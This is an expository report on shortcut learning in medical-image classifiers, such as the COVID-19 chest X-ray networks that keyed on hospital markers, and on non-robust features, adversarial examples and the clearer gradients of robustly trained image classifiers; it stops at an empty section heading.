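Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Positive images were scarce, so these groups typically took them from one source and the negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach and examined what such networks learn.

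The first data set DeGrave and colleagues used combined 408 positive images, which a public repository had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second, meant to be fairer, took its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections that covered different periods and different numbers of hospitals. In both data sets, any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly, which they call worst-case confounding.

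DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two data sets and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the second. Networks trained on the second had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images from it and 0.70 on the first. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance when tested on the other data set. Performance dropped even for networks trained on the fairer data set.

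As with the blood test, the internal test could not have revealed the problem, because a network that recognised only the source would have scored a perfect AUC of 1. Zech and colleagues could expose this kind of problem by scoring each hospital separately, but that was impossible here. Computing an AUC requires images both with and without the disease, and each source supplied only one kind.

A drop in performance on external data does not prove that a network uses shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. One was that the networks had learned real signs of COVID-19 that were rarer in the new data. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish images were labelled using laboratory tests, which can be positive even when a patient's X-ray looks normal. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted a Spanish image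 as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. It also dropped when they used simpler networks.

### What the COVID-19 networks were using

To find out which parts of the image mattered, the researchers computed attribution maps with a method called Expected Gradients. The score of pixel $i$ in image $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

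where $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a comparison image drawn from a set $D$ (here, the COVID-negative training images), and $\alpha$ sets how far the image is blended from $x'$ towards $x$. If the network simply computed a weighted sum of pixels, the score would be the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and its average value in the comparison images.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. But they also often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows drawn on images for publication. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these areas reflect differences in how patients were positioned.

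The researchers also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. Two other networks learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, which trained the first pair to reproduce any differences between positive and negative X-rays that the second pair could detect. A penalty for failing to recover the original image when converting it back discouraged needless changes. The generated images differed from the originals in lung opacity, a genuine sign of disease, but often also in their markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned these images to their new class, so the changes together were enough to reverse the prediction, but this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

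DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the suspected cues one at a time. In one example, they put the marker from a positive image onto a negative one. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so the probability rose from about one in a million to about one half. As a control, they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size 1,000 times, which rarely had as large an effect. The reverse marker swap lowered the positive image's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%, so the marker was an important cue but not the only one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5.

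The external test showed that accuracy was not robust to a change of hospital, but many causes could have explained this. The maps and generated images used to interpret the classifiers suggested particular causes, and the edits confirmed that some of them affected the output.

Interpretation also matters because an external test can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both data sets. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both, a network could use sex to raise its external score without detecting any sign of the disease. An external AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how much a network has learned about COVID-19. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. This seems plausible, but they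 did not measure how much of the external performance came from shortcuts.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that the way these data sets were put together would lead to shortcuts, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where they worked. Zech and colleagues had described the markers two years earlier. It is unclear whether an engineer with no such suspicion would have noticed the problem from the explanations.

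In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then took images that the trained model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the class that went with it. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used models that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue as the normal models.

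They tested three kinds of explanation:

- attribution maps, from four methods
- concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined through examples (they used a method called TCAV)
- rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction

The attribution maps worked fairly well when the researchers knew about the tag and computed maps for images that contained it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. But the maps also produced false alarms, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 even for normal models, which did not rely on the tag. A highlighted marker is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, and DeGrave and colleagues needed their swaps to show that their models did. Concept scores also detected the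 tag and stripes, with fewer false alarms. Neither kind of explanation reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for images without the cue and compared the shortcut model's maps with the normal model's. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their results are less clear, because the two models' maps did differ on hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But an engineer usually has no normal model to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag cannot show the tag.

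Their experiment with people avoids this difficulty. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For models that did rely on a shortcut, the median answers were:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
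|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when warned.

Confirming a suspected shortcut is therefore much easier than finding an unsuspected one. Someone who suspects the marker can choose images that contain it, check whether the map highlights it, and swap it to see whether the prediction changes. Without that suspicion, they have to notice the marker among everything else the map highlights, and may interpret a bright corner as a marker, a border or a shoulder. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. The images generated by DeGrave and colleagues come closer to revealing unsuspected shortcuts because they show differences between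 two groups that nobody has named in advance, though a person still has to work out which differences are medically relevant.

These experiments covered a limited set of methods and artificial cues, so they do not rule out better tools. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some explanations may be effective.

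### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Medical imaging has since moved towards foundation models, which engineers train on large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem persists, though some provide much more direct evidence than others.

Many of these models still encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy from the models' internal representations of chest X-rays. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have given 31.9%. The classifier's accuracy for the institution, out of 37, was 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

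A model can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information to identify disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, gives an example from pathology. A researcher removed most of the information about the hospital from the representations of a model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of UNI's performance at identifying disease on that test evidently did not depend on information about the hospital.

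Chest drains provide more direct evidence of reliance. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and medical text. Five of them detected collapsed lungs better when the patients had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in their main test, so its result isn't evidence that it avoided relying on drains.

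The size of this effect depends on the model and how engineers adapt it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained new classifiers on top of MedCLIP, one of the same six models, without changing MedCLIP itself. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, compared with 0.940 and 0.770 for an earlier network they cite. They read their results as evidence that MedCLIP is vulnerable to shortcuts, but a gap of 0.028 is small, and three of the five images they inspected that were labelled as having no drain did have one.

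*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of the swap test. Its image generator adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while keeping most of the patient's anatomy the same. The researchers edited normal X-rays this way and tested four existing models on them, including two foundation models. Adding one disease also raised the models' predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, a foundation model, for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart as a side effect. Training a new model on a mixture of real and edited images improved its AUC on external data for five of six conditions.

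Researchers also still combine data in ways that let models learn shortcuts. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with a Canadian breast screening programme in which only 149 of 5,997 cases looked suspicious. They then added only abnormal cases from two other collections to the training data. The AUC on the Canadian test set fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. A classifier using the same pretrained network could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, even though they had processed all the images identically.

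Better data collection may help more than better explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test a data set for one specific shortcut. These tests showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The classifiers again test only for suspected shortcuts, so those three collections could still contain others.

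## Predictive patterns in images that people cannot see

Image classifiers also use patterns that people cannot see, unlike the metal marker in the corner of a chest X-ray that misled the COVID-19 classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns help classifiers label ordinary photographs correctly, and that attackers exploit them to make adversarial examples. Until then, most researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations that better training might remove.

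### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. In this report's terms it is an input feature. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale $f$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

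It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but loses or reverses its correlation with the label under attack.

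An invented example shows how a feature can be invisible, accurate and fragile at once. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each value is 0.002 above its usual level in one class and 0.002 below it in the other. Each value also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the 0 to 255 scale, this is a shift of half a grey level in noise of about 13 levels, so nobody could see it. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.0009. A classifier that checks only whether the average is above or below its usual level would be right about 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every value one grey level towards the other class would cut its accuracy to about 2%. The correlation in the first formula would fall from 0.91 to −0.88 under this attack.

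Nothing in ordinary training favors furriness over this average, because using either one lowers the loss. Adversarial training does favor furriness, because the attack changes the average so that it becomes evidence against the correct label.

### Removing the non-robust features from a data set

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then a network trained in the ordinary way on images without them should be harder to attack. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

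1. Train a network adversarially. Let $g(x)$ be its activations in the layer just before the final classification.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random, regardless of its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second image by gradient descent until its activations are close to $g(x)$.
4. Give the adjusted image the label $y$ and add it to the new data set.

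The features that the robust network uses now have about the same values as in $x$, so they still predict the label. All other features should keep their values from the randomly chosen image, so they should not predict the label. This assumes that the adjustment in step 3 does not change the other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they built a second data set the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about two grey levels.

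| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust-filter images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, ordinary-filter images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the vulnerability does not come from the training method alone. The new network was still much less robust than the one used as the filter. The control's images mostly look like the randomly chosen images they started from, so their labels look wrong, but a network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly.

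### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They added a small perturbation, of length at most 0.5, to make the classifier assign the image to the target class, and then relabelled the image with that class. A photograph of a cat might look almost unchanged but now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

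They made two versions. In one, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer was labeled "dog".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

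Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%.

A perturbed image of a cat labelled "deer" shows why this works. The image still has a cat's ears and whiskers, but the perturbation has added the invisible pattern that the first classifier associates with deer. When the targets are random, cat ears appear about equally often with every label, so they barely help the network predict the label. The invisible deer pattern repeatedly appears with the label "deer", so the new network learns to connect the two. Real photographs of deer contain the same pattern, and the network therefore labels them correctly. If the pattern had been a quirk of the first classifier, absent from real photographs of deer, the new network would have learned nothing useful.

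The version with fixed targets is a harder test because the visible features match the wrong label. Cat ears always appear with the label "deer", so a network that learned from ears would label every real cat a deer. But the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the data set with an adversarially trained classifier, which relies less on invisible patterns, a network trained on it gave the true label for 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

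Non-robust features also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. If both models learned the same invisible patterns from similar data, a perturbation that changes those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target data. Adversarial examples made for the first classifier more often fooled the designs that learned more from this data.

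### What an explanation in human terms leaves out

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and an explanation attributes this to the pointed ears. If the classifier also relied on a pattern that people cannot see, the explanation is incomplete, however convincing it sounds. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that techniques for making explanations look cleaner can hide patterns that the model uses. One such technique is SmoothGrad, which produced the maps that some participants in the dog-breed study saw.

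This is a strong argument against explanations built from things people can see in the image, but people may still be able to describe a pattern they cannot see. In the invented example, "the classifier averages all the pixel values and checks whether the result is high or low" is a complete explanation that anyone can understand. A heat map of the same classifier would be uniform and almost uninformative. The CIFAR-10 experiments show that predictive invisible patterns exist but don't provide such a description of them, so one is still missing for real classifiers.

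Ilyas and colleagues think the remedy has to come during training, by building in human preferences about which features a model should use. Adversarial training does this to some extent, and the gradients of the resulting models look more meaningful to people. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 95.25% to 90.83%.

### Objections from the Distill discussion

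In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters reproduced the main results on mislabelled images, and that nobody reported a failed attempt. The participants disagreed about what the results mean.

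One worry was that visible features had leaked into the perturbations. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. A dog pushed towards "cat" ends up at −0.9 and still looks like a dog. But across a data set with random targets, images labelled "cat" score slightly higher on average than images labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that difference. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple linear classifier on provably robust features only. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target data, well above chance, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target data. The 63.3% figure therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but the objection does not undermine the 43.7% figure. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that this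 possibility was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target version.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not behave like features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the correct answer. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The network trained in that experiment gave the true label for only 2.5% of ordinary test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned only from the visible features.

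He also built a task that he argued has no non-robust features. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A large network that had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing a model's bugs will therefore not be enough to make it robust. Their experiments support this claim rather than the stronger one their paper's title suggests.

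Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks also complicates the idea that networks prefer non-robust features. When he limited the change to each pixel, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one (40.4% against 23.7%). When he instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, the network gave the true label more often (33.2% against 27.3%). The preference seems to depend on the attack and on the details of training.

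A third objection was that the effect does not require perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, until it was 63.1% accurate on the test set, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. He left these images unchanged but gave them the network's wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace describes this as distillation, in which a new model acquires what a trained model has learned by training on the labels it assigns.

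Engstrom and colleagues replied that distilling features is what they had in mind. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn that green suggests a frog. This helps on the test set only because green does predict frogs there. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbed images carry labels from a trained network too, but the new network learned nothing useful about the true classes from them. The reply works, but a green background is a visible feature, so Wallace's result means that learning from wrong labels is not enough to show that a pattern is invisible. Showing that also depends on the perturbations being small and on the visible features in the fixed-target data being misleading.

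The formal definition also has a flaw. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two ways to construct a feature that meets the definition. The first combines many weak, fragile features into a single strong one, as in the invented example of the 3,072 pixel values. The second mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its predictive power comes from the robust part. The original team agreed that their definition allows such mixtures. They argued, however, that their experiment rules them out as the explanation, because an attack on a mixture would change only the useless part and the robust part would therefore teach the new network the wrong class.

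Hendrycks and Gilmer, two other commenters, see non-robust features as one case of models relying on superficial correlations, which is also how the chest X-ray classifiers failed. They think researchers should study other kinds of change besides small perturbations. The original team agreed with them.

### Later tests of the account

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and ran each adversarial image through them. They then scored the image by how much the copies' predictions changed, compared with how much they would change between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the two changes are about the same size, so the attack has probably changed a feature that all the networks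 use. A score near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8. So weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones nearly always change shared features. Bugs are also easier to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the images that Crawford and colleagues had designed to exploit bugs returned to their correct class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images remained misclassified.

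They could also test the claim that fixing bugs is not enough. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 3 grey levels from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network, and accuracy under an attack of 5 grey levels stayed at 0.7%. These results support the narrower claim that the original team defended in 2019.

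The evidence for the filtered data set is weaker. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt it and found that a network trained on it was only 2.0% accurate under an attack of 8 grey levels, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used as the filter. Most of the successful attacks again changed shared features. When they used the new network as a filter, the resulting images looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one. Non-robust features had come back, even though the procedure was supposed to remove them from the data. They conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data set. This allows for explanations that start inside the network, such as the superposition account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

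Medical images contain such patterns too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks with small images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Networks trained only on the perturbed images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found.

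The more practical result is that adversarial training improved accuracy on images altered by blurring, noise, changed contrast or compression in every task except pneumonia detection. For the tissue slides, it raised accuracy on altered images from 24.89% to 45.78%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08%. For retinal scans, accuracy on altered images rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. Mouton and colleagues attribute the large drops in accuracy on altered images to non-robust features. That is plausible, but adversarial training also changes other things about a network, and their altered images are artificial. The same gain may not appear at a new hospital, where the shift might be a different marker or a different mix of patients.

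### Real patterns or artefacts

The experiments show that patterns people cannot see predict labels on new photographs from the same source. They leave open whether the patterns belong to the photographed objects or come from the way networks process images. Philosophers of science call the second kind of pattern an artefact, meaning a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

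Artefacts can carry real information and still mislead people. The pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the same change to measure speed, as weather forecasters do. Similarly, approximating a signal with a sum of smooth waves produces an overshoot wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for its height. It could help someone time heartbeats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could endanger the patient.

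If non-robust features are artefacts, a classifier that uses them may be accurate because of patterns that should not be interpreted as facts about cats or lungs. But these features could also be real patterns that human eyes miss. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, and birds can see contrasts in each other's plumage that are invisible to most people. Discarding every pattern that people cannot perceive would remove information of this kind, and in a science such as protein folding it might make predictions much less accurate.

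One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the same pattern appears under very different methods, just as Levins wanted different models to agree on a result. The five network designs of Ilyas and colleagues pass only a weak version of this test, because they all learned to predict labels from the same kind of data. The four extra copies that Crawford and colleagues trained are even more alike, so a high score on their measure could reflect an artefact that all the copies share.

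In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the method more by looking at self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of them. Non-robust features that worked well for ordinary classifiers were of little use there, while robust features transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is the best evidence so far for the artefact view, although a real pattern could also fail the test if it helps a network name an object but not reconstruct a picture of it.

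### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Adversarial examples can also look like explanations themselves. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction, such as "you would have got the loan if your salary had been $5,000 higher and you had one loan fewer". To find one, a program can solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\, y_{\text{des}}\big),$$

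where $d$ measures how far the new input $x'$ is from the original, $d'$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between them. The same formula produces adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020) call the two formally equivalent and locate the difference in what the change means to people.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees that the two have the same formal definition, and names two differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual explanation only has to be classified differently from the original input, correctly or not. A counterfactual explanation must also be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example may be further away as long as the model misclassifies it.

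In his loan example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. Her ability to repay has not changed, so if the original refusal was correct, the new decision is an error and the false application is an adversarial example. But "with two more pets, you would have got the loan" is also true of the model, and an engineer would learn from it that the model relies on pets.

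When a classifier labels a perturbed photograph of a cat "deer", an engineer who compares the photograph with the original sees two identical cats. The classifier is therefore responding to something other than the visible animal, but the engineer cannot tell what by looking at the images.

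## Why robustly trained image classifiers have clearer gradients

Adversarial training makes an image classifier's gradients clearer. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as a picture, for classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and broad ImageNet animal classes. The picture looked like noise for classifiers trained in the ordinary way, but showed the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones. They only rescaled the values and clipped extremes, so the clarity came from the model and not from a smoothing technique such as SmoothGrad.

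They also ran projected gradient descent while allowing much larger changes to the image than in training (for the ImageNet classes, a Euclidean length of up to 40 instead of 1). Attacks on the ordinary classifiers still produced noisy copies of the original photograph, while attacks on the robust ones often produced images that a person would assign to another class.

Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found it under randomised smoothing too, so adversarial training is not the only way to get it. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image.

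### The cost in accuracy

The clearer gradients come with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reported these results for CIFAR-10, where the limit is the largest change per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, both in training and in the attack:

| Limit | Robust classifier, no attack | Robust classifier, attacked | Ordinary classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
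| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Without an attack, the ordinary classifier scored 92.20%. When training examples were scarce, adversarial training sometimes raised accuracy on unattacked images, most clearly on digits, but with more data it lowered that accuracy.

To explain the trade-off, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each weak feature is almost useless alone, as in the invented example with 3,072 pixel values, but their average has the same sign as $y$ 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can reverse that sign. The same attack hardly changes the strong feature,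 which has size 1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

They proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this task has accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under attack. This follows from the cases where the strong feature and the weak ones indicate different labels. Without an attack, these are the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, they are the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two situations, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its accuracy to $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$.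 In the remaining attacked cases, every feature indicates the wrong label, so they do not raise this limit.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The example above supports this objection. The attacked weak features typically favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to one. Given those odds, someone who knew the whole distribution would change their answer too. The task resembles classifying photographs only if people decide what the right answer is and ignore the weak features.

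*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between the two is not intrinsic to image classification. Nearly identical images from different classes are so rare that the test sets contain none, so nothing in those data prevents a classifier from being both accurate and robust. This undermines the claim that the trade-off is inevitable, but the measured drop in accuracy remains. Tsipras and colleagues had already accepted that a perfect classifier might exist even if existing models get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns.

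### Recovering and generating images

Robust and ordinary classifiers also differ in their activations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined these with the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to filter their training images. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its activations in the layer before the final classification matched those of another. If the first photograph shows a dog and the second a crab, the result with an ordinary network has almost the same activations as the crab but still looks like the dog. With an adversarially trained network, it looks like the crab. The method also worked with this network when the researchers started from random noise, and for objects from classes that the network had never trained on. When they limited how much the pixels could change, they could still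 match the ordinary network's activations closely, but not the robust network's.

Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that strongly activate a single unit of this layer. For robust networks, the search added recognisable patterns such as stripes to the starting image, and the same unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. For ordinary networks, researchers usually get recognisable pictures only by adding a constraint that favours natural-looking images. It is then hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network rather than the constraint, so a picture made without a constraint is better evidence about the network.

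Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the training images of a class, then followed the gradient of a robust classifier to make that class more probable. The same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened small images and turned horses into zebras.

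On ImageNet, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The score is high when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower. The researchers suggested that the Inception Score overstates the images' quality because they are in effect adversarial examples, which often make other classifiers confident too. Still, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier's gradients also steer a dedicated image generator better than an ordinary classifier's do.

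### Distance to the decision boundary

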